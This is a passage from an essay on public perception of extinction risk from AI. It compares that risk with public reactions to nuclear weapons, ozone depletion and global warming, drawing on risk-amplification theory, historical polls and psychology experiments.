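When a hazard is socially amplified, as in Goiânia, much of the damage comes from public reactions that ordinary risk assessments leave out. A minor AI accident could cause damage this way, but extinction could not, because nobody would be left to react.

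Value-threatening hazards change institutions and ways of life faster than society can adapt, so people can't agree on a response. Because AI is developing quickly, this reasonably describes how a society might fail to prevent a catastrophe, but it better describes AI's effects on work, schools and friendship, which people can already see.

The ideological and value-threatening kinds therefore fit best, though neither fits closely. All five were meant to describe harm that is already happening somewhere while most people fail to see it. Extinction from AI has not happened, and newspapers around the world have reported the warning. Most people have heard of the danger, so it is not hidden, but few rank it high.

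### Amplification by experts

Public discussion of a risk can grow without any accident, as it did with AI. In *The role of experts in the public perception of risk of artificial intelligence*, Neri and Cozman (2020) applied the framework to Twitter data from 2007 to 2018. They found that the risk people associated with AI was mostly existential, such as human extinction, and that this association became popular after the last quarter of 2014, when the BBC reported Stephen Hawking's warning that AI could end mankind. They conclude that experts speaking in public, rather than actual disasters, drove public perception of the risk.

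This is a serious objection to the simple view that people ignore a danger until something goes wrong, but it does not show that the public was alarmed. People who post about AI on Twitter are an unusual group, and a post linking AI with extinction may be a joke or a film reference. Neri and Cozman also note that reconstructing how the idea spread would require a further study of the network. More than eight years after Hawking's warning, very few Americans picked AI as the most likely cause of human extinction.

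Neri and Cozman mention new companies, new institutes and a White House policy initiative as secondary effects. After Three Mile Island and Goiânia, public fear went on to affect markets and governments. With AI, the effects seem to have reached institutions while most of the public stayed calm. Neri and Cozman's data end in 2018, long before the warnings of September 2026, so they cannot show whether that pattern lasted.

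Ordinary users also amplify risks from AI, but often different ones. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (a 2026 analysis of online discussion) describes people who build a sense of danger by listing one consequence after another and referring each other to what others are saying. Their examples include fake crime stories that look like local news, doubt about established historical facts and the death of traditional websites. People can come across these harms while browsing. According to Kasperson and colleagues, heavy coverage of one risk also draws attention away from others, so such talk could make AI seem more dangerous while leaving extinction a lower priority.

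### Explaining after the fact

Critics object that the framework can explain any outcome once it is known. Kasperson and colleagues write that direct experience of a hazard and networks of friends may each amplify or attenuate the risk. If the 2023 statement had caused a panic, the famous signatories, the heavy coverage and the comparison with nuclear war could have explained it. The experts' disagreement and the lack of a dramatic event can equally explain why it didn't, so the framework would not have helped anyone predict the public's response.

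Its creators conceded much of this from the beginning. They called it a "fledgling conceptual framework", not a finished theory, and left open whether a later theory could predict public reactions. *The social amplification of risk framework* (Kasperson, Webler and colleagues, 2022), a retrospective, describes it as an umbrella for combining social, psychological and cultural theories of risk. That is a fair defence, but it means most of the predictions have to come from those theories.

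Some patterns seem to hold across cases. *Social amplification of risk: the media and public response* examined how physical damage, media coverage and public perceptions contributed to the social and economic effects of 128 hazard events. It found that amplification substantially shaped those effects and varied systematically with the characteristics of the risk. Kasperson (2012), in *The social amplification of risk and low-level radiation*, adds that events people dread or poorly understand are the most likely to have wide effects, and that distrust of the institutions in charge plays an important part. By that standard, AI meets the conditions for a large public reaction to an accident. But past events can't reveal much about a danger that has not yet produced one.

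Another objection is that the word "amplification" suggests a risk has a true size that society exaggerates or plays down. A commentary from the James Hutton Institute, a Scottish research centre, notes that people have questioned what exactly is being amplified since the framework was introduced. The 1988 article denies that there is any "true" risk for society to distort, and even treats amplification as a correction to technical assessments, which leave out real harms such as lost trust. Yet it also warns of "underestimation" and of erroneous information in the media, which makes sense only if some estimates are better than others. The creators' position is easier to defend if the baseline is what experts believe, whether or not they are right, and the Reactor Safety Study is a reminder that they may be wrong.

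AI lacks even that baseline because experts disagree so widely. The American public's median estimate of 15% would amplify the risk relative to AI researchers' median estimate, but greatly attenuate it relative to Yudkowsky's. Relative to the signatories' request to make preventing extinction a global priority, the public attenuates the risk whatever estimate it gives pollsters, because so few voters rank AI that high.

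## Nuclear weapons in 1946 and in the early 1980s

In 1945, physicists who had built the atomic bomb warned the public that it could destroy civilisation. According to *A peril and a hope* (Smith, 1965), they stressed that no country could keep a monopoly on the bomb, that there was no effective defence against it, and that a nuclear arms race would probably end in ruin. They could point to two cities the bomb had already destroyed, yet most Americans stayed calm. In 1982, about a million people gathered in New York to demand an end to the nuclear arms race.

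### The atomic scientists' campaign

The scientists first campaigned against the May-Johnson bill, which would have imprisoned people for up to ten years for breaking atomic secrecy. The American Physical Society describes their lobbying and publicity that autumn and winter as unprecedented. Congress dropped the bill and in 1946 put atomic energy under a civilian commission.

International control of atomic weapons was much harder to win. In October 1945, only 17% of Americans wanted the new United Nations Security Council to control the making of atomic bombs, and 85% approved of the bombing of Japan, according to *How Einstein, Oppenheimer and Other Scientists Failed to Convince Americans* (Melillo, 2023). In February 1946, William Higinbotham, who chaired the Federation of American Scientists, asked the War Advertising Council to help change the public's mind. Radio spots ran on quiz,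 crime and comedy programmes from late summer. In one, listeners heard that they were sitting on a keg of dynamite.

The spots asked people to read newspapers, form discussion groups and remember that their vote might someday matter. Melillo blames the campaign's failure largely on this vague advice. The scientists assumed that people who knew the facts would act on them, and never explained how an individual could help bring about international control. They disagreed among themselves, and their allies were split between a stronger United Nations and a world government. They also failed to raise enough money for a pamphlet that would have told listeners more.

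A clearer message might have won more support at home, but international control also depended on the Soviet Union. Meanwhile, Americans were growing warier of the bomb but more in favor of continuing to make it. In Gallup polls reported by Time, the share who thought developing the bomb had been a good idea fell from 69% in September 1945 to 55%. Over part of the same period, the share who wanted to keep making atomic bombs rose from 61% to 70%.

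### "I let the government worry"

In June and August 1946, before and after the US Navy's atomic tests at Bikini Atoll, researchers surveyed Americans about the bomb. Eberhart (1947) reported the results in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, and the book *American opinion on world affairs in the atomic age* (Cottrell and Eberhart, 1948) followed. Nearly everyone (98%) had heard of the bomb. Half said they were not at all worried about it, many others said very little, and only a quarter admitted to being worried.

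Eberhart's article gives no figure for how many people expected an atomic attack on the United States, but it shows that few of those who weren't worried denied the danger. Only one in seven of them said there was no real threat, for example because America alone had the bomb or would find a defence. A smaller group felt personally safe because they were old or lived far from any likely target. Most accepted that the bomb was dangerous and gave reasons for not worrying that would fit almost any distant problem. They said that worrying was useless, that they were too busy, or that the government and scientists should deal with it. One man who was earning a dollar a bushel picking apples said "Let it come" and saw no reason to worry about the bomb.

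Some people found comfort in the bomb's power. They said that a victim would never feel it, or that no government would dare start a war in which the bomb might be used. The prospect of catastrophic and uncontrollable harm gave these people a reason to stop thinking about the subject, although research on dread treats such harm as a source of alarm.

Correcting people's beliefs would probably not have made them much more worried. Well over a third expected the United States to develop a defence before other countries had the bomb, though the scientists disagreed. But the unworried were only a little more optimistic than the worried about this and about how soon other countries would have the bomb. People also didn't always draw the obvious conclusion from what they believed. Most of those who opposed sharing the bomb's secret with the United Nations had just said that other countries would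 develop the bomb fairly soon.

Public ignorance was a bigger obstacle to the scientists' proposal. A third of Americans could not say, even roughly, what the United Nations was for. Those who could were overwhelmingly against letting it control the bomb, which most of them thought meant giving the secret to foreigners.

The bomb was also a low priority. When Gallup's institute asked Americans in October 1945 to name the most important problem of the coming year, 42% said jobs and 2% said controlling the atomic bomb. That was reasonable, because no other country had the bomb until 1949. Eberhart expected people to change their minds quickly if the danger became imminent.

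### Fallout in the milk

In the 1950s the danger became visible. According to *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984), an American test series in 1954 spread radioactive ash over 7,000 square miles of the Pacific and sickened Japanese fishermen 85 miles away. Radioactive rain fell on Chicago in 1955, and strontium-90 turned up in wheat and milk in 1959. Schools held air-raid drills. The new National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy campaigned against testing with an advertisement that showed the paediatrician Benjamin Spock frowning at a small girl. In 1959, 64% of Americans listed war, especially nuclear war, as the nation's most urgent problem.

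Even that figure may be a poor measure of private worry. The Harvard Crimson reported that in the sociologist Samuel Stouffer's 1954 survey of 6,500 Americans, only 8% worried most about war and other world problems. The five years between the surveys may explain some of the gap, but people can also call war the country's chief problem and still worry more about their own bills.

The alarm faded quickly after the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1963 to stop testing nuclear weapons above ground. By 1965 only 16% listed war as the most urgent problem, and it soon disappeared from the list. A student peace group that had once drawn hundreds of delegates to its conventions attracted 25 in 1964 and disbanded. Yet the arms race continued, and the United States carried out more tests, now underground, in the five years after the treaty than in the five years before it.

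Boyer concedes that some of the relief was reasonable, because relations between the two powers had improved and war had become less likely. But he also thinks the danger became harder to picture once there were no more mushroom clouds. Cheerful publicity for nuclear power, a jargon that only professional strategists understood, and the Vietnam War all drew attention away from the weapons. The test ban had given campaigners part of what they asked for, and few people kept pressing for more once the remaining danger was out of view.

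### The freeze

At the end of the 1970s nuclear war was in the news again. In December 1979 NATO decided to station new American missiles in western Europe, and Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan. Ronald Reagan became president in 1981 and expanded an arms build-up already under way. The defence researcher Randall Forsberg had proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Campaigners called this the freeze.

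The proposal was short enough to print on a ballot, and peace groups, churches and town meetings took it up. On 12 June 1982 about a million people rallied for disarmament in New York. Senators Edward Kennedy, a Democrat, and Mark Hatfield, a Republican, sponsored a freeze resolution, which Reagan opposed. The House passed a version in 1983, but the freeze never became government policy.

Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, reviewed more than 50 studies and reported that 77% of Americans supported a mutual freeze. Support hardly differed between men and women, old and young, or rich and poor. She also cited evidence that support for such a measure had been steady since 1945. The freeze campaigners were therefore asking for something most people already wanted, whereas the atomic scientists had asked the public to accept something it strongly opposed.

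Even so, the ordinary American was not much more alarmed than in 1946. In a Pittsburgh survey, people put the chance of nuclear war in their lifetimes at one in three on average. Nationally, about 70% rated their own chances of surviving such a war as poor, up from about 40% in the 1950s. But the typical person seldom worried about nuclear war and did nothing beyond telling pollsters that a freeze was a good idea. Fewer than one in 150 American adults attended the New York rally. The biggest change since 1946 was in the size and organisation of the active minority.

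Fiske found that activists' opinions were only somewhat stronger than other people's. Activists also differed in thinking about nuclear war often, for several minutes a day, and in believing that citizens acting together could prevent it. Survivalists, who built shelters and stored food, thought war was likely and impossible to prevent, but they expected to live through it and said they were not worried. These studies can't show whether confidence makes people join a movement or joining gives them confidence, though probably both happen.

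By the early 1980s, frightening events, a simple demand, strong organisations and open disagreement among politicians had all come together, so it is hard to say which change since 1946 mattered most. Disagreement among politicians was not enough in the late 1960s, when they argued sharply over a missile defence system and the Senate approved it only narrowly, but the wider public took little notice. Organisations and a famous supporter were not enough in 1946, when the scientists had both, including the most famous physicist in the world. The campaign against testing around 1960 had visible fallout and a demand that anyone could understand, and the freeze campaign had the missiles and a one-sentence proposal. Visible events and a simple demand are therefore the best candidates, though a handful of episodes in one country can't settle the matter.

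### 100 million people watch a nuclear war

On 20 November 1983 the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on the United States and its aftermath in Kansas. About 100 million people watched it, according to *Remember! It's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012). If people were calm only because they could not picture nuclear war, the film should have alarmed them.

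Several research teams had planned surveys around the broadcast. Schofield and Pavelchak surveyed households two weeks before it and again afterwards (*Fallout From The Day After*, 1989). Crossen, Smith and colleagues telephoned random samples of Americans before and after the film on the same evening, so other news had little time to affect the answers (*Before and after the day after*, 1986).

Fiske cites more than a dozen reports that found the film had no effect on people's views of nuclear policy. It did not measurably change what people thought about arms control, defence spending or their leaders' handling of war and peace. Nor did it make nuclear war seem more likely, or make people feel more able to prevent it. The White House, Congress and the networks did not receive a flood of letters or calls. Some viewers rang a toll-free number or contacted anti-nuclear groups, but mostly to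 ask for information.

The film did make viewers more pessimistic about shelters, medical care, food and their own chances of surviving an attack. Some felt more worried, though not every study found this. Viewers also thought about nuclear war more often, but this effect faded within several weeks. People who had not watched the film also thought about the subject more, so the publicity around it probably mattered more than the film itself.

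These null results are strong evidence that one frightening broadcast does not create a movement, but they have limits. With 77% already in favour of a freeze, support had little room to grow. Some publicity preceded the broadcast, so the early surveys may have reached people who were already thinking about nuclear war. Like the radio spots of 1946, the film proposed no policy and suggested nothing viewers could do. The finding that the film did not make nuclear war seem more likely is harder to explain away, since the average person thought it fairly unlikely and could easily have raised that estimate.

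Reagan, who had the power to act, saw the film a month early and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". Craig (2023) argues in *The Day After* that the film and other events of that autumn led Reagan to reverse his rhetoric and policy towards the Soviet Union. But in the same diary entry, which Mental Floss quotes, Reagan concluded that the country must do all it could "to have a deterrent" and prevent a nuclear war. His first response, at least, was to hold more firmly to what he already believed, which Fiske describes as the usual effect of drawing attention to an issue.

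Around the same time, the astronomer Carl Sagan and his colleagues were campaigning to tell the public about nuclear winter, the possibility that smoke from burning cities would chill the earth and ruin harvests. Powell describes in a master's thesis how they put publicity ahead of normal scientific review. Their work gave people a specific account of how a nuclear war might threaten the human species. Their campaign also makes it harder to credit the film alone with any later change in opinion or policy.

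### Psychic numbing

The best-known explanation for public calm about nuclear weapons comes from the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who interviewed survivors of Hiroshima. He found that they had coped by shutting down their feelings, which he called psychic numbing. He later applied the idea to everyone who lived under the threat of nuclear war. People normally accept their own death partly because they expect their children, their work or nature to outlast them. A nuclear war could destroy all of these. On Lifton's account, people cannot face that loss, so they deaden their feelings about what they know to carry on as usual.

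Boyer finds the idea suggestive but points out that it cannot explain why concern rose in the 1950s, collapsed after 1963 and returned around 1980. The bomb threatened people's children and their work throughout, so something else must have determined when people felt the threat.

The idea is also difficult to test, because a frightened person seems to confirm it and a calm one can be said to be suppressing the fear. Some therapists found deep dread of nuclear war in their patients, but Fiske notes that these patients were not typical of the public. She warns researchers who worry about nuclear war against assuming that everyone else secretly does too. People who believe that nothing they do will make a difference have a good reason not to dwell on the danger, even if they are not suppressing any fear. This explanation is also much closer to what people told the interviewers in 1946.

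Paul Slovic, a psychologist who worked on the 1978 hazard ratings, later studied a simpler kind of numbing, in which each additional death moves people less than the one before. In one experiment, he and his colleagues found that people valued saving 4,500 lives more in a refugee camp of 11,000 than in a camp of 250,000. In another, people gave more money to help one hungry child, identified by name, than to help millions described in statistics. Adding the statistics to the child's story reduced donations.

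These findings have better experimental support than Lifton's theory, and they could explain why a warning about eight billion deaths does not frighten people eight billion times as much as a warning about one. But they concern people's feelings about victims whom others might rescue, whereas in a nuclear war or an AI catastrophe, the person hearing the warning would be among the dead. This kind of numbing also cannot explain the changes over time, since the number of possible victims did not fall in 1963.

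Later research has done little to decide between these explanations. *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons* (Kause, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) found 256 suitable articles on the subject published since the Cold War, but the field still consists mostly of scattered, one-off studies.

### Is extinction worse than near-extinction?

The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. He expected most people to think the bigger difference was between peace and the first war. Parfit thought it was between the two wars, because survivors could rebuild civilisation, while extinction would end it for good.

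Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, turned this into an experiment. They replaced war with an unspecified catastrophe and 99% with 80%, so that recovery would seem more plausible. With eight billion people alive, the first step, from no catastrophe to 80% dead, adds 6.4 billion deaths. The second step, from 80% to 100%, adds 1.6 billion. Someone who counts only these deaths should find the first step four times as bad. But the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimates that at least 10¹⁶ people could live in the future. If their lives count equally, the second step is more than a million times as bad as the first.

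Most participants ranked no catastrophe as best and extinction as worst. The researchers asked only these participants which step was worse, and classified those who chose the second as finding extinction "uniquely bad". Different groups read different versions.

| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe kills 80% or 100% of people | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
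| Catastrophe kills 80% or 100% of zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Catastrophe makes 80% or 100% of people sterile | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder to consider the long-term future | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Survivors' descendants enjoy a very long, happy future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Fewer than a quarter of the general public found extinction uniquely bad in the basic version. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the victims, who are almost as numerous in a near-extinction, and don't think about the future unless someone mentions it. The zebra version supports this conclusion, since people presumably feel less for individual zebras. The sterility version, in which nobody dies, had a clear effect in Britain but not in the United States.

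Slovic's kind of numbing may also play a part. If how bad a disaster felt grew with the square root of its death toll, killing 80% of humanity would feel 89% as bad as killing everyone. But numbing alone cannot explain why the share who found extinction uniquely bad more than tripled in the version with a happy future, since the death tolls in both versions were the same.

The experiment helps explain why the word "extinction" means more to the people who campaign to prevent it than to their audience. It does not explain the lack of alarm, because someone who thinks killing 80% of humanity is nearly as bad as killing everyone has good reason to fear both.

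People also rank preventing extinction below everyday problems. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked 251 Americans to order eight issues by importance. Preventing extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. In another of their surveys, the median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5% but said it would have to reach 30% for preventing extinction to be society's top priority.

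Coleman and colleagues then tried to change people's priorities. They asked some participants first to consider a risk to a city of one million people, which made the much larger stakes of extinction easier to see. This lowered the median chance of extinction at which participants said it should become the top priority from 20% to 9.5%, but they gave it no more priority over other issues. Training people to multiply the chance of a disaster by the harm it would cause did not raise the priority they gave extinction either, but it lowered their median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12% to 5%.

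The researchers suggest that such priorities may be relatively fixed. But in their own figures, people who had received neither treatment leaned slightly towards preventing extinction in the first experiment and slightly towards everyday issues in the second. The two groups had answered different questions beforehand, so these priorities may be less fixed than the researchers suggest.

In one survey, 92% of participants said that humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly. But when asked who could make a meaningful difference, participants rated governments highest, at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, and ordinary citizens lowest, at 3.0. Many of the Americans interviewed in 1946 had said much the same about the bomb.

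## The ozone layer and global warming

The atomic scientists never explained what one listener could do about the bomb. When chemists warned in the mid-1970s that gases from spray cans threatened the ozone layer, people could simply stop buying the cans. Many Americans did so before anyone had measured any damage to the layer. In the 1980s climate scientists warned about carbon dioxide, another invisible gas, which would do most of its harm decades later. Many people told pollsters they were worried, but nothing like the spray can boycott followed.

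### The boycott of spray cans

Manufacturers used chemicals called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) to cool refrigerators and to push the contents out of aerosol cans. They don't burn, and they react with almost nothing. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland explained that this stability could be dangerous because it lets CFCs last long enough to drift into the upper atmosphere, where ultraviolet light splits them and frees their chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, the gas that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet rays, and the reaction does not use the chlorine up. In 1971, scientists had estimated that losing 1% of the ozone would cause 7,000 more cases of skin cancer a year.

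Nobody could observe the damage to the ozone layer. Resources' *Aerosol Sprays Timing the Phaseout*, an article from the late 1970s, summarises what the US National Academy of Sciences concluded in September 1976. If releases continued at the 1973 rate, they would eventually destroy about 7% of it, but only 3.5% in the first 50 years. Past releases had probably destroyed about 0.5%, while natural swings reached 5% in either direction. The academy saw no imminent danger and thought the government could safely wait two years for better data.

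Consumers had already begun to cut back. World use of CFCs had been growing by about 10% a year, but it fell by about 15% between 1974 and 1975, which Resources attributes to bad publicity. The whole decrease came from the United States, which accounted for about half of world use, so American use must have fallen by around 30%. The recession of those years may explain part of the decline. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007) reports that American demand for aerosol sprays soon dropped by more than half.

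An executive at DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, told a Senate panel that the theory was "purely speculative", and the company warned of the cost to an industry that employed more than 200,000 Americans. But in 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that other companies followed, which put as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. Within a month of the academy's cautious report, federal agencies began announcing plans to phase out the sprays. The United States banned all but essential uses in 1978.

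Public interest then faded, much as it had after the nuclear test ban of 1963. Refrigerators, car air conditioning and foam still used CFCs, and by the mid-1980s growth in these uses had more than offset the decline in aerosol use. In *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*, the psychologist Elke Weber (2006) uses the term "single action bias" for this tendency to stop after one step. Farmers who worried about global warming in the early 1990s typically changed one thing, such as their irrigation or crop pricing, and then stopped. Weber suggests that the first step relieves people's worry even if the danger remains.

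### The ozone hole and the hot summer

In 1985 British scientists reported a "hole" in the ozone layer over Antarctica, where ozone had fallen by 40% since 1957. Scientists had expected a slow, slight thinning, and they argued about whether CFCs or natural causes were to blame. They were still arguing in September 1987, when governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve CFC production by 2000. Industrialised countries later went further and officially ended production on 31 December 1995, according to a White House account.

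Global warming reached the front page of the New York Times in 1981, but coverage was dropping by 1984. *The Public and Climate Change Since 1980* (2026), a history from the American Institute of Physics, describes how coverage surged in 1988. On 23 June, the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate hearing "with 99% confidence" that a long-term warming trend was under way. He had suggested to a senator's staff that such a hearing would work better in hot weather, and Washington reached a record temperature that day. Drought was ruining crops, and Yellowstone National Park burned later that summer. American newspapers printed ten times as many articles on global warming in 1988 as in 1987, and members of Congress introduced about 32 climate bills.

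The table combines poll figures from AIP with others from Kasperson, in *Climate Change, The Media, and Public Awareness*.

| Date | What Americans told pollsters | Ozone loss | Global warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 | Had heard or read about it | – | 38% |
| 1982 | Very concerned | – | About 12% |
| 1983–1985 | Named it when asked for environmental concerns | Not on the list | Not on the list |
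| 1986 | Very serious, once the pollster had explained it | – | 24% |
| December 1987–January 1988 | Very serious | 47% | 33% |
| September 1988 | Had heard or read about it | – | 58% |

Americans' actions on ozone depletion and global warming differed more than their answers to pollsters did. A poll in the winter of 1987–88 found a gap of only 14 points between concern about the two dangers. That poll was taken after the Montreal Protocol, so it can't show that public concern produced the agreement. A few years earlier, people asked to name their own concerns had mentioned neither danger.

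In the same winter poll, warming ranked 24th of 28 environmental hazards, well behind toxic waste and nuclear accidents, even though concern about it was fairly high. After Hansen's testimony, majorities in several polls called the greenhouse effect very or extremely serious and said they worried about it at least a fair amount. Press coverage fell in the cold winter that followed but stayed well above its old level. Over the next decades, most Americans came to feel vaguely that someone should act, while doubt grew on the political right. The recent YouGov and Gallup polls show the same gap between the concern people express about climate change when asked and the priority they give it, so the gap is not unique to AI.

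### A broken shield

The sociologist Sheldon Ungar assumes that most people know little science and have few reasons to learn more. *Knowledge, ignorance and the popular culture* (2000) argues that people will still take in a scientific idea if a "bridging metaphor" connects it to something they already know from popular culture. The ozone layer was described as a shield, and anyone who has seen a film about spaceships knows that a failing shield means danger. The greenhouse metaphor for global warming doesn't suggest danger in the same way, because a greenhouse is a place where plants thrive.

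Ungar also argues that ozone loss produced a "hot crisis", in which a danger feels immediate, concrete and relevant to daily life. Skin cancer was a familiar disease that could strike anyone who sunbathed. Susan Solomon, a leading researcher on the ozone hole, told Science News that people had understood the link between ozone loss and skin cancer (*Contrasting the concerns over climate and ozone loss*). The remedy also involved a familiar product, the spray can. Sunstein points out that spray cans were not central to anyone's life and that people could give them up with little sacrifice.

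Some evidence supports this account. According to AIP, newspapers and television ran many more stories on warming than on ozone even when attention to ozone peaked, so the amount of coverage can't explain ozone's success. The image of the damaged shield was also powerful enough to shape how people understood warming. For *American Lay Conceptions of Global Warming*, Kempton (1990) interviewed Americans from all walks of life and found that they fitted warming into what they already knew, including ozone depletion.

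In most European countries, the public was fairly indifferent to ozone loss in the 1970s, even though Europeans also got skin cancer and could picture a shield as easily as Americans could. Something else must have alerted Americans, possibly an earlier argument over supersonic airliners. *The evolution of policy responses to stratospheric ozone depletion* recounts how that argument had already made ozone a political issue in the United States.

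Ungar's earlier work also does not explain the boycott well. In *The Rise and (Relative) Decline of Global Warming as a Social Problem*, Ungar (1992) argued that environmental warnings succeed when they "piggyback" on dramatic events, and that interest wanes as the event recedes. That describes the summer of 1988 and the Antarctic hole well, but Americans had begun to give up their spray cans ten years before the hole appeared in the news. In 1975 there was a theory and a great deal of publicity, but no dramatic event. The boycott is also an exception to the idea that people need to see an accident before they respond to experts.

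### Substitutes and DuPont

The rival explanation is that ozone depletion was easier to solve. Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (2019) notes that CFCs had only a few modest uses and that their makers also sold other chemicals, while fossil fuels run most of the economy and many large companies sell little else. The article expresses doubt that fear of cancer produced the Montreal Protocol. Magraw (2008), replying to Sunstein, also stresses that climate change has far more causes than ozone depletion and requires far more measures to address.

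DuPont's accounts support part of this. The boycott had left American producers with too many factories, and the real price of CFCs stayed flat for more than a decade. By 1986 DuPont could expect to earn more by selling substitutes, but customers would not buy them while CFCs remained available, so only a ban across many countries could create the market. In September 1986 DuPont came out in favour of international limits, after an industry alliance it had helped to organise had done the same. Maxwell and Briscoe consider this the critical moment in the controversy.

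The industry expected the substitutes to cost five to ten times as much as the main CFCs. They were still affordable because the coolant made up only a small part of the price of a refrigerator. If it made up 1%, a tenfold increase in its cost would raise the refrigerator's price by 9%.

Fear of cancer still affected the outcome, partly through economic analysis. When Reagan administration officials disagreed about controls in 1987, the president's economic advisers calculated that the benefits of preventing skin cancer deaths far exceeded the costs. Their analysis and the Environmental Protection Agency's predicted more than five million additional skin cancer deaths by 2165 if there were no controls. Sunstein argues that the United States would have gained from the cuts even if no other country had made them. By contrast, influential studies predicted that the United States would lose from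 the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate agreement, which it never ratified.

Each explanation works better for one stage of the story. DuPont's interests can't explain the boycott, because the company spent heavily on defending CFCs and lost, and the boycott happened too fast for it to bring a replacement to market. They explain much more about 1987, though the boycott had by then made CFCs less profitable and given DuPont less reason to defend them. Both explanations include an easy remedy, and two cases are too few to show how much the image of the shield would have achieved without one. The sociologist Riley Dunlap, in The New Republic's *What the Ozone Scare Can and Can't Teach Us*, accepts both explanations.

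In 1975, shoppers worried about the ozone layer could replace aerosol deodorants with pump sprays that did nearly the same job. People who fear extinction from AI have no similar substitute. They could stop using chatbots, which might cost the companies money, as the boycott of sprays cost DuPont, but they would lose whatever they found AI useful for.

### Learning from descriptions and from experience

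To explain why global warming did not frighten people, Weber argued that they process danger in two ways. One is fast and automatic and produces feelings such as fear. The other takes effort and follows rules, such as those of probability. When the two disagree, the feelings usually prevail, and they respond most strongly to personal experience. By 2006 few Americans had noticed any serious harm from warming, so most knew of it only from scientists' abstract, statistical descriptions of the distant future. They could therefore conclude that the danger was serious without feeling afraid.

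Weber's evidence includes an experiment with two decks of cards. Every card in one deck was worth $9. In the other, nine cards in ten were worth $10 and the rest were worth nothing, so the average was also $9. Only 24% of people chose the safe deck when they learned about the decks by turning over as many cards as they liked, compared with 72% when they saw a chart of the contents instead.

Someone who samples the risky deck by drawing seven cards, putting each one back, has a 48% chance of never drawing a worthless card. People also give recent draws more weight than earlier ones. Suppose a disaster that does 100 units of harm strikes once every 20 years, so the average harm is 5 units a year. Each year, people move their estimate of the danger one-fifth of the way towards that year's harm. Starting from zero, their estimate rises to 20 after a disaster, falls to 16 after one calm year and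 drops below 5 after seven. They then underrate the danger for the 13 years until the next disaster.

The availability heuristic has a similar effect, because recent events are the easiest to remember. Sunstein notes that the heuristic can make people overrate a danger as well as underrate it. People could easily think of droughts and fires in the hot summer of 1988, but less easily after the cold winter of 1989, though scientists' estimates of the danger had hardly changed in between.

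The card experiment supports only half of Weber's argument. It shows that people stay calm about a rare event they have not experienced, but also that a plain description makes them more cautious. In Weber's vaccination example, too, the people who rely on a description are more frightened. Parents who read that one child in 14,000 has a seizure after a vaccine sometimes refuse it, while doctors who have seen thousands of healthy children recommend it.

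Weber recognises that people sometimes exaggerate small risks they read about and sometimes ignore them, as when they fail to buy subsidised flood insurance. Weber suggests the difference may depend on how much dread a hazard evokes. People who think of warming as a gradual change may feel little dread, because they imagine they could move from Miami to Vancouver. If so, the content of a description matters, as well as the fact that people are relying on one.

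The public response to ozone loss suggests the same thing. In 1975 nobody had felt the ozone layer thin and no instrument could detect it, yet a description was enough to change what people bought. Perhaps the description worked because nearly everyone has been sunburnt, an experience close to the harm. Warnings of extinction from AI rarely offer anything comparable. Weber also expected people to become more alarmed about warming as more of them suffered its effects, though possibly too late. Alarm about extinction could not grow this way.

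### Psychological distance and the letters from 2050

Psychological distance is how remote something feels from a person's own life. It depends on how far away an event is in time and place, how different the affected people are from oneself, and how uncertain the event is. Weber draws on a theory by Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman, who argue that people think about distant events in abstract terms and near ones in concrete detail. For example, people think of coastal flooding in 50 years as a general idea, but a hurricane due tomorrow makes them think about which windows to board up. Because people respond emotionally to concrete details, the sacrifices of acting now feel more real to them than the distant benefits.

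The theory seems to fit warming, but the evidence is mixed. Half of the expected damage from ozone loss was more than 50 years away, yet Americans still gave up their aerosol sprays. By September 1988, most Americans who knew of the greenhouse effect expected to see the climate change in their lifetimes. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research and reports that people who see climate change as less distant generally do more about it, but that some studies find no link or the reverse. One work it cites argues that most people already see climate change as real and immediate.

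Powdthavee and colleagues then tested whether a personal message could make the danger feel closer. They showed 1,654 American parents two possible versions of 2050, one with strong climate policies and one without. Some parents read a factual report. Others read the same content in an AI-written letter from a stranger living in 2050. A third group gave their child's name, age and location, and the AI wrote the letter as if it came from that child as an adult. Afterwards the parents rated a package of climate policies from 1 to 7 and decided whether to give a 50-cent bonus to a tree-planting charity.

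Both letters made parents feel more empathy for people living in 2050, but neither had a detectable effect on support for the policies, and a letter from a parent's own child worked no better than one from a stranger. Average support was 0.01 points lower after the stranger's letter than after the report, and 0.05 points lower after the child's. Donations were three and four percentage points more common after the letters, but differences that small could be due to chance.

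Parents with more empathy supported the policies more, by about half a point for each extra point of empathy. If empathy had caused that difference, the stranger's letter should have raised support by about a third of a point. Either empathy doesn't have that effect, or something else cancelled it out. Powdthavee and colleagues found one possible reason in an unplanned analysis. Parents who read the letters thought the good future less likely than parents who read the report did. The letters also barely changed fear and the motivation to act, the emotions most closely linked to support.

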